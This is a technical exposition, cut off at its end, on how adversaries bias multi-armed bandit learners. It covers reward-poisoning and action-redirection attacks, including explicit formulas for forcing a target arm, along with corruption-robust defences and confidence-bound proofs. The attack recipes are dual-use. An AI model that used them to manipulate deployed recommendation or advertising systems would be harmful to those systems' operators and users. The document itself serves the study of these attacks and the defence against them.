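# How adversaries that change a learner's actions bias its estimates, and how confidence bounds can limit the error

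## Background: how a learner estimates the value of its options

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm called the learner repeatedly chooses among several options. After each choice it receives a reward, but it does not see the rewards the other options would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lists recommendation, online advertising, clinical trials and network routing among the current uses. An adversary who interferes with the choices or the rewards can push the learner's estimates of the options' values away from the truth. To see how far, we first need to know what the learner's estimates look like when it is not under attack.

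*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as one of its running examples. The site shows each visitor one headline, and the visitor clicks or doesn't. Each headline is an arm, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. There are K arms and T rounds, one round per visitor. In the stochastic version, each arm i has a fixed reward distribution, and each reward from that arm is an independent draw from it. The expected value of a draw is the arm's true mean, μ_i. For a headline, this is the share of all visitors who would click on it. The true means are unknown to the learner at the start.

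Write μ_b for the true mean of the best arm. The gap of arm i is Δ_i = μ_b − μ_i, the expected loss each time the learner picks arm i instead. Regret is the total of these losses, the expected reward that the learner forgoes by not always having the best arm:

regret = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i]

Here N_i is the number of rounds in which the learner chose arm i. If one headline draws clicks from 20% of visitors and another from 10%, each showing of the weaker one loses a tenth of a click on average. To keep regret low, the learner must therefore choose poor arms rarely. It can't avoid them entirely, because a site that shows only the first headline will never find out whether the second is better.

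### From an average to a confidence radius

The learner's estimate of an arm is its empirical mean, the average of the rewards it received in the N_i rounds in which it chose that arm:

μ̂_i = (1/N_i) · (sum of the rewards received after choosing arm i)

Twelve clicks in fifty showings give an average of 0.24. The true mean could easily be 0.2 or 0.3, so the learner needs a measure of how far off its average might be.

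That depends on how widely individual rewards vary. They are usually assumed to be sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ. Formally, a reward X with mean μ is σ²-sub-Gaussian if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real number λ. Normal rewards with standard deviation σ satisfy this with equality, and any reward between 0 and 1, such as a click, satisfies it with σ = 1/2.

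Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error of an average. For N independent rewards with mean μ, in the form that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, use,

P(|average − μ| ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp(−Nη² / (2σ²))

Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for η. The result is a confidence radius, a distance from the average within which the true mean lies with probability at least 1 − δ:

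η = σ √(2 log(2/δ) / N)

All logarithms here are natural. For clicks, with δ = 0.05, the confidence radius is about 0.136 after 100 showings and about 0.0136 after 10,000. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as much data.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, but a bandit learner decides how many samples to take based on the rewards it sees. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, calls this the delicate point of the analysis. Slivkins gives a small example in which an algorithm chooses an arm in rounds 1 and 2, chooses it a third time only if both rewards were 0, and then never chooses it again. Suppose the arm pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. Whenever there are three samples, the first two must be zeros, so the three rewards can't be treated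 as independent coin flips. Even without any tampering, this stopping rule raises the expected empirical mean to 13/24, about 0.54, while the true mean is 0.50.

Slivkins avoids this problem with a reward tape, an imaginary strip of T cells for each arm, filled with independent rewards before the first round. The j-th time the learner chooses an arm, it receives the reward in cell j of that arm's tape. For each j separately, the average of the first j cells uses a fixed number of independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the bound holds for every j at once, it also holds for whatever sample size the learner reaches, regardless of how it chose its actions.

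Getting it to hold for every j at once takes the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. There are K arms and at most T sample sizes per arm, hence KT statements that could fail. Give each a failure probability of δ/(KT), and the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The radius becomes

σ √(2 log(2KT/δ) / N)

The number of statements appears in the radius only inside the logarithm, because Hoeffding's bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially, so a slightly wider radius makes each failure much less likely. With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, ten million statements must all hold at once, but the radius is only about 2.3 times as wide as for a single statement.

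Jun and colleagues divide up the failure probability unevenly, which removes the need to know T. They allot 6δ/(π²KN²) to sample size N. Since the sum of 1/N² over all whole numbers is π²/6, the total is again δ, and the radius is

β(N) = √((2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/(3δ)))

Liu and Lai, in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, work with the same expression.

### The UCB rule

A learner could test all arms equally and then commit to the leader, but it would waste many rounds on arms that were plainly bad early on. The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, uses the radius to steer the testing. After trying each arm once, the learner computes for every arm the highest value still plausible, and chooses the arm for which that value is largest:

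choose the arm i that maximises μ̂_i + 3σ √(log t / N_i)

The mean and the count include only the rounds before round t. An arm can rank first because its average is high or because the learner has rarely tried it, and both are reasonable grounds for choosing it.

The second term, the bonus, is a confidence radius whose failure probability falls as the round number t grows. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average of a given sample size differs from the true mean by more than the bonus in a given direction is at most t^(−4.5). There are fewer than t possible sample sizes, so a union bound keeps the probability of such an error at any of them below t^(−3.5), and the sum of this bound over all rounds is finite.

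Other versions of the rule use a different constant. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced the rule as UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1, with the bonus √(2 log t / N_i). For such rewards σ is 1/2, and the bonus above equals √(2.25 log t / N_i), which is nearly the same. Liu and Lai, as well as Jun and colleagues, attack the version with 3σ, and Zeng and colleagues still use it.

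Suppose the site has two headlines, A and B. It shows each once; the visitor who sees A clicks, the one who sees B doesn't. With σ = 1/2 the next three rounds might go like this:

| Round | A: mean, showings | A: mean + bonus | B: mean, showings | B: mean + bonus | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00, 1 | 2.57 | 0.00, 1 | 1.57 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50, 2 | 1.75 | 0.00, 1 | 1.77 | B | 0 |
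| 5 | 0.50, 2 | 1.85 | 0.00, 2 | 1.35 | A | … |

In round 4 the learner picks B although A has the better average. B's bonus has risen from 1.57 to 1.77 without new data, because log t grew while B's count stayed the same, and A's bonus has shrunk because A was shown a second time. Another failure then lowers B's value again. Values above 1 are impossible as click rates and mean only that one or two showings are too few to rule out any click rate. Because log t never stops growing, UCB never permanently drops an arm, but it returns to poor arms at longer and longer intervals.

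### Why poor arms get few choices

How often does it return? Assume that every arm's true mean lies within one bonus of its average. Slivkins calls this the clean event, and once it holds, the rest is algebra without probability. If the learner chooses a suboptimal arm i in round t, then

μ_i + 2·bonus_i ≥ μ̂_i + bonus_i ≥ μ̂_b + bonus_b ≥ μ_b

The first step holds because arm i's average overshoots its true mean by at most one bonus. The middle one is the UCB rule itself: arm i had the larger total. The last holds because the best arm's average falls short of its true mean by at most one bonus. Comparing the two ends gives Δ_i ≤ 2·bonus_i = 6σ√(log t / N_i), and therefore

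N_i ≤ 36σ² log t / Δ_i²

Once the learner has chosen arm i more often than that, the arm's bonus is too small to make up for the gap. Auer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own bonus, that the expected number of choices of arm i is at most 8 log T / Δ_i² plus a constant of about 4.3, which covers the rounds in which the clean event fails.

For the headlines with click rates of 20% and 10%, a million visitors and σ = 1/2, the upper bound on showings of the weaker headline is about 12,400. Ten times as many visitors would raise this bound by only about 2,100.

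These are ceilings, and the real counts are lower. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, derive what the count actually settles at, for normally distributed rewards and a bonus that uses log T throughout. The intuition is fairly simple. Late in the run the learner has chosen the best arm so often that its bonus is close to zero, and its total sits just above μ_b. A poor arm gets another turn only when its own bonus is about as large as its gap. Setting 3σ√(log T / N_i) equal to Δ_i gives

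N_i ≈ 9σ² log T / Δ_i²

This is a quarter of the ceiling. In the example it is about 3,100 showings, or 2,800 if we solve the equations in full and count the best arm's small remaining bonus. The site would lose about 280 clicks in a million visits. In a simulation by Jun and colleagues with two arms and no attack, UCB chose the worse arm 156 times in ten million rounds. The approximation gives a similar number, 145, if the gap and the noise scale are both 0.1, as in that paper's parallel experiment on another learner.

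Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any strategy with reliably low regret must choose each suboptimal arm a number of times that grows at least as fast as log T. For normal rewards, the minimum is 2σ² log T / Δ_i², so UCB with the 3σ bonus explores about four and a half times as much as necessary.

The formula is wrong when arms are nearly equal. With a gap of 0.001 and a million rounds, it predicts 31 million choices of the weaker arm, more than the total number of rounds. Han and colleagues show that the logarithmic formula is accurate only for gaps well above σ√(K log T / T), about 0.0026 here. Below that, the learner cannot tell the arms apart in the time it has and splits its choices almost evenly. Their equations predict about 437,000 choices of the weaker arm in the million rounds. The harm is limited because each of those choices loses only a thousandth of a click on average.

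When the arms clearly differ in value, a good learner collects very little data on the ones it avoids. In the headline example, fewer than 3,000 of a million records are for the weaker arm. This is efficient as long as the records are correct, but a small number of false records can greatly shift the estimate for an arm the learner rarely chooses.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

All of this assumes that the reward the learner records for an arm came from that arm. Auer and colleagues point out that rewards of different arms may depend on each other, and that even the rewards of a single arm need not be independent. Their bounds for UCB1 only require that each new reward recorded for arm i has expectation μ_i, whatever the earlier ones were. A reward from another arm violates this requirement because it has that arm's expectation instead. The learner has no direct way of detecting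 this. It computes the radius from σ, the count and a logarithm, and none of these changes when a reward comes from the wrong arm. The interval keeps narrowing around an average that may be approaching the wrong value.

The notation distinguishes two arms, which textbook treatments don't need to do. The chosen arm, I_t, is the one the learner selects in round t. The executed arm, I_t^0, is the one that produces the reward.

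Even without an adversary, the action a deployed system carries out can differ from the one its algorithm chose. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a learning service that Microsoft built and used to pick articles for its MSN site. Editors there sometimes lock an item in place, for instance during breaking news, and the lock can override the algorithm's choice. Typical systems then log only the article that appeared on the page. This credits the click to the right article but loses the algorithm's choice, which the service needs because it weights each reward using the probability with which the algorithm chose the action. If the log kept only the algorithm's choice, clicks on the editors' article would be credited to an article that nobody saw, which is the kind of error this report examines. Rewards also tend to arrive late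 and along a separate data path, so the system has to match each one to its decision afterwards, and the paper describes this kind of distributed collection as a common source of data errors.

An attacker could interfere at any of these hand-offs. Jun and colleagues consider an adversary who alters the reward, either when the system joins it to its arm or later, when the pair is sent to the module that updates the learner. Liu and Lai consider an attack on the outgoing message. In a large application, the learner's decision crosses a network before anything acts on it, and an attacker who intercepts the packet can substitute another arm. This attacker controls only which arm's distribution the reward comes from, whereas one who rewrites rewards directly can enter any number.

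## 2018 and 2019: altered rewards and the first corruption budgets

Two groups studied reward corruption in 2018, one from the attacker's side and one from the defender's. In both settings, the system executes the arm the learner chose, but an adversary changes the reward before the learner records it.

Jun and colleagues designed attacks in which, each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the reward it produced, subtracts some amount α_t, and passes the result to the learner. The attacker knows the noise scale σ but not the arms' true mean rewards. It wants the learner to choose a target arm, possibly the worst one, in nearly every round, while keeping the total change, the sum of |α_t|, small.

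An attacker who did know the true means could easily make the learner favor the target arm. Whenever the learner chooses another arm, the attacker lowers the reward by that arm's lead over the target, plus a little more. The target then appears to be the best arm, so a good learner chooses all other arms only about log T times. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the total change is also of order log T. Raising the target's rewards would produce the same ranking, but the attacker would then have to change rewards in almost all T rounds.

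Without the true means, the attacker has to work from averages. Against UCB, it waits until the learner chooses some other arm i and then subtracts just enough to bring that arm's empirical mean down to

μ̂_target − 2β(N_target) − Δ_0

where β is the confidence radius from the background section and Δ_0 is a margin of the attacker's choosing. The attacker never touches the target's own rewards. The target's average therefore stays within β of its true mean, and it can't later fall by more than 2β(N_target). So arm i remains at least Δ_0 behind, and the learner returns to it only when its bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i), has grown larger than Δ_0. This limits the number of choices to

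N_i ≤ 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ_0²

which is essentially the earlier count for a poor arm, with the attacker's margin in place of the true gap. With Δ_0 close to σ, the total change is of order log T.

In a two-arm simulation of ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse arm 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack. The attacker made most of its total change to the rewards at the beginning, since a few large subtractions kept the better arm's average down for a long time.

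The same paper attacks ε-greedy, a learner that chooses a random arm with a small probability ε_t and otherwise the arm with the highest average. The attacker keeps every other average below the target's, so the learner chooses other arms only in random rounds. If ε_t shrinks in proportion to 1/t, about log T of the T rounds are random. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the learner chose the target 9,994 times under attack, compared with 6 times without it.

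An attacker who knows T in advance can use a wider margin against UCB, and then needs to alter the rewards by a total of only order √log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) proves that this rate is close to the minimum.

Jun and colleagues put no limit on how much the attacker can subtract from a single reward, but rewards such as clicks have a limited range. With σ = 1/2, two arms and δ = 0.05, 2β is about 3.1 if the learner has shown the target once, so the attacker would have to push the other headline's average below −2. An average of clicks can't be negative, so the published attack needs either rewards that can take any value or a different analysis.

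### An attack on any good learner

These attacks are built around a particular learner's rule. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed that requirement. Their attacker keeps its own averages of the unaltered rewards, written μ̂⁰. When the learner chooses an arm i other than the target, the attacker subtracts

max(0, μ̂⁰_i − μ̂⁰_target + β(N_i) + β(N_target))

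With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies within β of the attacker's average for that arm, so this amount is always at least arm i's true lead over the target. The target again looks best, whichever rule the learner follows. Liu and Shroff prove that the attack succeeds against any learner with regret of order log T, using changes to the rewards that total order log T.

The attacker changes rewards by more than necessary early on, while β is still large. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the general attack changed rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised one against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends reward attacks to every learner whose regret per round tends to zero, with a total change to the rewards that becomes negligible relative to T.

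Liu and Shroff also consider a site that updates its learner overnight from the day's log, which an attacker can edit all at once. They ran 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and logs of 1,000 records, with the worst arm as the target. In every trial, the edited log would make the learner choose the target next with at least the required probability. Measured by the root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the size of the rewards for ε-greedy, less than 2% for UCB, and less than 5% for Thompson sampling, which chooses arms by drawing from a probability distribution over their values.

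### A known budget: widen the radius by C/N

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies the defender's side, namely how much a limited amount of falsified data can hurt when most of the data is genuine. One of its examples is click fraud, in which bots run searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click, so that the advertisement seems unpopular.

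A budget C limits how much the adversary can falsify the rewards. The largest change it makes to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds, is at most C. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a falsified click, which changes a reward from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, uses one unit of the budget.

Suppose the learner knows C. Write each recorded reward as x_s + c_s, the genuine reward plus the adversary's change. The empirical mean then splits into two parts:

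μ̂_i = (average of the x_s) + (1/N_i) · (sum of the c_s)

The changes in the rounds where the learner chose arm i can't add up to more than C, so the second part is at most C/N_i in size. Hoeffding's inequality takes care of the first part. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all arms and all sample sizes at once,

|μ̂_i − μ_i| ≤ √(log(2KT/δ) / N_i) + C/N_i

The bound therefore holds even if the adversary influences how often the learner chooses each arm.

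The same budget can distort an arm's estimate more when the arm has fewer records. Let C be 300 in the headline example, with 3,000 showings of the weaker headline out of a million. C/N is then 0.1 for that headline, as large as the gap between the two click rates, and 0.0003 for the other. The added term also shrinks faster than the noise term, and is smaller beyond about 4,900 showings (with δ = 0.05). A fixed budget therefore matters less as data accumulates, but C/N does not shrink if the falsified share of an arm's records stays constant.

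Lykouris and colleagues use this radius in active arm elimination, a learner that chooses all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra term keeps the learner from dropping the best arm. Without it, an adversary can get that arm dropped by falsifying rewards in about log T early rounds.

The price is that poor arms also survive longer. Two averages can each be off by one radius, and each interval extends by another, so the learner is certain to drop arm i only when the radius is below Δ_i/4. It is enough for each of the two terms to be below Δ_i/8, which requires

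N_i ≥ 64 log(2KT/δ) / Δ_i² and N_i ≥ 8C / Δ_i

Each choice of arm i loses Δ_i in expectation. The budget therefore adds about 8C to the regret for each poor arm, whatever its gap. Lykouris and colleagues state a looser regret bound of O(Σ_i (log(KT/δ) + C) / Δ_i), where O(x) means at most a constant times x. They remark later in the paper that C need not be divided by the gap. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) proves the sharper bound, O(Σ_i log(KT/δ) / Δ_i + KC).

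### An unknown budget: parallel layers

Widening the confidence radius to account for C increases a learner's regret even when nobody attacks, and C is unknown in most applications. Lykouris and colleagues address both problems with random sampling.

The construction starts with two copies of the elimination algorithm, each with its own records. In each round the learner runs the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. If the adversary must fix its changes before this draw, each unit of corruption reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C. Of at most C units in total, the slow copy therefore receives at most one in expectation, and with probability at least 1 − δ it receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3. A small, logarithmic widening of its confidence intervals is then enough to protect it. The fast copy has no such protection and may wrongly drop the best arm, but it must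 also drop every arm that the slow copy drops. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still has.

For an unknown budget there are about log T layers instead of two, and the learner runs layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), giving any leftover probability to the first. If C is 1,000, layer 10 runs about once in 1,024 rounds and receives less than one unit of corruption on average. The learner doesn't need to know which layers run rarely enough to tolerate the corruption, because whenever a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. The slow layers therefore eventually correct the fast layers' mistakes.

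In the meantime, the fast layers may keep choosing a poor arm. Before layer 10 has seen enough of it, they can choose it on the order of K·C times for every time that layer 10 does. This is why C multiplies the other terms in the regret bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

O( Σ_{i≠b} [(K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ_i] · log(KT/δ) )

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the layered method to continuous ranges of options, again with an adversary who doesn't know the learner's current choice.

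### Making the budget an added cost

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the layers with a single learner called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs of growing length. At the start of each epoch, it estimates every arm's gap from the previous epoch alone and plans to choose arm i n_i times, with n_i proportional to one over the square of the estimated gap. In each round, it picks arm i with probability n_i/N, where N is the length of the epoch. It never permanently drops an arm, and corrupted data from one epoch directly affects only the next epoch's estimates.

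Random choice also dilutes the corruption here. Suppose BARBAR is set to choose some arm 1,000 times in an epoch of 100,000 rounds, and the adversary falsifies that arm's reward by a full unit in 500 rounds. BARBAR will choose the arm in only about five of those 500 rounds, so the arm's average moves by about 0.005. In general, the paper bounds the error by 2C/N plus a noise term, where C is the epoch's share of the corruption budget and N is the length of the epoch rather than the arm's own sample size.

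With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of BARBAR is at most

O( KC + Σ_{i≠b} (log T / Δ_i) · log((K/δ) log T) )

BARBAR's regret bound adds a term for the budget, which multiplied the earlier bound. Gupta and colleagues measure regret in true means and Lykouris and colleagues in altered rewards, but this changes the result by at most order C. On the hardest problems, with gaps near √(K/T), BARBAR tolerates a budget of order √(T/K) with almost no weakening of its bound, while the earlier bound is useless at that budget.

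Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms whose rewards are always 0 and 1, respectively. If the adversary swaps the two rewards at random in half of the first 2C rounds, the arms look identical, and any learner loses on the order of C. BARBAR can lose KC, because one thoroughly corrupted epoch wipes out what it has learned about all K arms, but the paper leaves open whether a better learner could avoid the factor of K.

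The constants hidden in the O are also large. BARBAR multiplies its planned sample sizes by 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T), which is about 9,000 for the two headlines with a million visitors and δ = 0.05. With that multiplier, it would still be showing both headlines equally often after the million visits. It would lose about 50,000 clicks, compared with about 280 for UCB without an attack. Smaller constants might well work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

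### Whether the adversary sees the choice first

Liu and Shroff prove that an attacker with a budget of about log T can defeat every good learner, yet BARBAR withstands far larger budgets. They attribute the difference to the order of moves. In the defenders' model, the learner first fixes a probability for each arm. The adversary, who knows the past and sees the current rewards of all arms, then sets an altered reward for every arm. The learner draws an arm only after that. The attackers in the other two papers act after the draw.

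The dilution depends on this order. Let Y_t be 1 if the learner chooses arm i in round t, which happens with probability q, and 0 otherwise. The change that enters the arm's records is Y_t · c_t. If the adversary fixed c_t before the draw, the expected change is q · c_t, so only a fraction q of the budget reaches the records in expectation. An adversary who already knows Y_t can set c_t to zero whenever Y_t is zero, so its whole budget reaches the records. In the epoch of 100,000 rounds, the same 500 units would then shift the arm's average by 0.5 instead of 0.005.

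With layers, the argument needs one more step because the adversary sees the chosen arm but not the layer that chose it. The adversary can often infer the layer from the arm. Once the fast layers have settled on a single arm, any other choice must come from a slower layer, and the adversary can save its budget for those rounds. The slow layers then receive far more corruption than their confidence radius allows for.

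Whether the adversary sees the learner's choice before changing the reward makes no difference for UCB. The data fully determine UCB's choices, so an adversary who knows the rule can work out the next one in advance. Lykouris and colleagues give this as the reason deterministic learners aren't robust even in their own model.

The order of moves can also be seen as a difference in how changes are counted. An adversary who commits first can plan for every case, for instance to withhold the click if a certain advertisement appears, and so can produce any records that an adversary who moves second could. But the defenders' budget includes the largest planned change in every round, even if it was planned for an arm that the learner then doesn't choose. Wang and colleagues count only changes to the chosen arm's reward. According to their comparison, the total change needed to make the best arm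 look worse than the runner-up can be as small as order log T by their count, depending on the learner, and order T by the defenders' count.

The appropriate budget depends on what an attack requires in practice. A click-fraud bot has to run a search whether or not the right advertisement appears, so the defenders' count seems reasonable for it. An intruder in the data pipeline, by contrast, sees each record and alters only the useful ones.

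The C/N term holds whether or not the adversary sees each choice, because it requires only that the changes to an arm's records add up to at most C and doesn't depend on randomness. Wang and colleagues use it against an adversary who does see each choice. The guarantees for unknown budgets do not extend to that adversary, and learners for that case came later. Liu and Lai's attacker changes the action instead of the reward, but also acts after the learner has chosen, so random sampling can't be relied on to dilute that attack either.

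## 2020: what the averages measure when actions are redirected

In the attacks of 2018 and 2019, the learner recorded a false reward under the right arm. Liu and Lai turned this around in 2020. In their model the reward is genuine, but the learner records it under the wrong arm. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner chooses an arm, I_t.
2. The adversary sees this choice and either lets it through or substitutes another arm. The result is the executed arm, I_t^0.
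3. The environment draws a reward r_t from the distribution of the executed arm.
4. The learner and the adversary both see r_t, and the learner records it under I_t.

Liu and Lai point out in their conference paper, *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, that the learner doesn't know the adversary exists, so in step 4 it treats every reward as the result of its own choice. Each redirected round counts as one unit of the adversary's effort, however much or little the reward changes. Regret depends on the rewards the learner receives, so the learner also loses when it chooses the right arm but the adversary executes a poor one.

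The adversary also records each reward, but under the arm that was executed. Its averages converge to the true means, as in the ordinary theory, while the learner's averages of the same rewards may converge to other values.

### Splitting the error into noise and offset

Let N_ij be the number of rounds in which the learner chose arm i and the adversary executed arm j. For a given i, these counts add up to N_i, and N_ii is the number of rounds without redirection. The mixture mean is the average of the true means of the executed arms, weighted by these counts:

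m_i = Σ_j (N_ij / N_i) · μ_j

The error of the empirical mean then has two parts:

μ̂_i − μ_i = (μ̂_i − m_i) + (m_i − μ_i)

The first is noise, the random deviation of the rewards from the means of the arms that produced them. The second is the offset, which equals Σ_j (N_ij / N_i) · (μ_j − μ_i). Only redirected rounds contribute to the offset, because the term for j = i is zero.

Suppose the learner chooses an arm with a true mean of 0.9 a thousand times, and the adversary redirects 100 of these choices to an arm with a true mean of 0.1. The mixture mean is

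(900 · 0.9 + 100 · 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.82

and the offset is −0.08, a tenth of the gap between the two arms. If the rewards are clicks, the 95% confidence radius for a thousand records is about 0.043. The learner will typically report an interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.86, which misses the true value.

The learner has μ̂_i and N_i, but it can't compute this split because the offset depends on the counts N_ij, which are available only to the adversary.

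### Liu and Lai's proof: sort the records by executed arm

The rewards recorded for an arm come from several distributions, and the adversary may choose among them in response to earlier rewards, so it isn't obvious that the average must approach the mixture mean. Liu and Lai therefore sort the records for arm i into groups, one for each executed arm j. All rewards within a group come from the same distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the group's average, μ̂_ij.

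The reward tape from the background section still works, but now with a separate tape for each pair of chosen and executed arm. The learner and the adversary together determine which tape supplies the next reward, and they do so before either has seen it. There are K² pairs. Liu and Lai allot a failure probability of 6δ/(π²K²N²) to each pair and sample size N, which again adds up to δ. This gives their Lemma 2: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all pairs and at all times,

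|μ̂_ij − μ_j| < √((2σ²/N_ij) · log(π²K²N_ij² / (3δ)))

Lemma 3 combines the groups. The noise in the learner's average is a weighted average of the errors in the groups:

μ̂_i − m_i = Σ_j (N_ij / N_i) · (μ̂_ij − μ_j)

Its size is at most the weighted sum of the sizes of those errors. Inserting Lemma 2 gives

|μ̂_i − m_i| < (1/N_i) · Σ_j f(N_ij), where f(N) = √(2σ²N · log(π²K²N² / (3δ)))

The learner doesn't know how its N_i choices divide into groups, so the bound has to hold for the worst division. The function f is concave, meaning that each additional record raises it by less than the one before. For a fixed total, the sum is therefore largest when all K groups are equally large, with N_i/K records each. Substituting this gives

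|μ̂_i − m_i| < (K/N_i) · f(N_i/K) = √((2σ²K/N_i) · log(π²N_i² / (3δ)))

The right-hand side tends to zero as N_i grows, so whatever strategy the adversary follows, the learner's average gets arbitrarily close to the mixture mean.

This radius is wide because the number of arms appears outside the logarithm. In the journal version, Liu and Lai write it as the ordinary confidence radius for a sample of N_i/K records and a failure probability of δ/K. With ten arms, a thousand records would therefore give the learner about as much precision as a hundred ordinarily do.

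The proof, rather than the attack, causes the loss of precision. With ten equal groups, each group's average is √10 times as noisy as an average of all the records. The proof adds up the sizes of the ten errors as if they all had the same sign, but some are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel out when the learner averages over all its records.

### A tighter radius: take the records in order

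We can use this cancellation by keeping the records in the order they arrived. We define X_n as the n-th reward recorded for a choice of arm i, minus the true mean of the arm that produced it.

The adversary chooses the executed arm before the environment draws this reward. Given everything that happened before the draw, X_n has mean zero and is σ²-sub-Gaussian, whichever arm the adversary chose and for whatever reason. The X_n therefore form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each term has expectation zero given the past, and their running sum is a martingale. The terms need not be independent.

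In symbols, the sub-Gaussian condition is

E[exp(λX_n) | past] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2)

Applying it to one reward after another, starting with the last, gives a bound for the sum S_n = X_1 + … + X_n:

E[exp(λS_n)] ≤ exp(nσ²λ²/2)

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its expectation. Applied to exp(λS_n) for a positive λ, it gives

P(S_n ≥ nη) ≤ exp(nσ²λ²/2 − λnη)

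The right-hand side is smallest at λ = η/σ², where it equals exp(−nη²/(2σ²)). The same argument applies to −S_n. Since S_n/n is the learner's average after n choices minus the mixture mean, we have

P(|μ̂_i − m_i| ≥ η after n choices) ≤ 2 exp(−nη² / (2σ²))

(If the learner never chooses the arm n times, set the missing terms to zero.) This is Hoeffding's inequality with the mixture mean in place of the true mean. A union bound over the K arms and all sample sizes, with the same allotment of failure probabilities as in the background section, gives

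|μ̂_i − m_i| < √((2σ²/N_i) · log(π²KN_i² / (3δ))) = β(N_i)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all arms and at all times. K is now inside the logarithm. What's more, the radius is exactly the one the learner would use if nobody interfered. Redirection doesn't make the average any less precise. The interval that the learner computes is still valid, but for the mixture mean instead of the true mean.

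The inequality used in this argument is usually called the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), Hoeffding proved it for sums of independent, bounded variables and discussed dependent ones, and Azuma generalised it to martingales with bounded steps. Shamir (2011) wrote out a proof for unbounded steps with sub-Gaussian tails in *A Variant of Azuma's Inequality for Martingales with Subgaussian Tails*, because he could find no convenient reference. His radius is about five times as large as the one above because he starts from tail probabilities instead of the exponential condition, and he expects the constant can be improved.

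*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives a form that applies directly to bandits. It multiplies each round's noise by a 0 or a 1 that is known before the noise occurs, such as an indicator of whether the learner chose arm i. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality and a union bound over up to T rounds then give a radius of σ√(2 log(2T/δ) / N_i) for one arm. Replacing δ by δ/K covers all K arms and reproduces the radius that Slivkins derived with a reward tape for a learner without an adversary. The paper applies its results to arms with fixed means, but the inequalities only require that the noise has expectation zero given the past and is sub-Gaussian. It also derives a bound that doesn't depend on T. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) obtains a similar inequality from another paper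 by Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors, for problems where the environment itself changes.

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) treat the general case, in which the target is the average of the conditional expectations, here the mixture mean. They note that the observations need not be independent or share a mean. The target may even be random, although it is not in any of their applications. Redirection does involve a random target, because the adversary can base its next substitution on earlier rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) also allows the conditional means to vary arbitrarily.

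The choice of inequality makes a considerable difference in practice. The table compares radii for clicks, with ten arms, δ = 0.05 and a thousand choices of the arm in question:

| Method | Radius around the mixture mean |
|---|---|
| Liu and Lai, Lemma 3 | 0.300 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding with β(N) | 0.101 |
| Howard and colleagues, closed-form bound | 0.074 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, bound without T | 0.068 |

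To reduce the radius to 0.1, the learner must choose the arm about 11,400 times with Lemma 3, but only about 1,020 times with β(N).

All of these bounds require the adversary to choose the executed arm before the reward is generated. If two arms each independently give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, an adversary that sees both outcomes in advance can execute an arm that gives 0 whenever there is one. The learner then receives a 1 only when both arms would have given 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average reward approaches 0.25, although every mixture of the two arms has a mean of 0.5. Liu and Lai's adversary can't do this, because it sees a reward only after executing an arm.

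### When the offset fades and when it stays

Let R_i be the number of redirected rounds among the N_i choices of arm i, and D the gap between the highest and the lowest true mean. Each redirected round replaces μ_i with a mean that is at most D away, so

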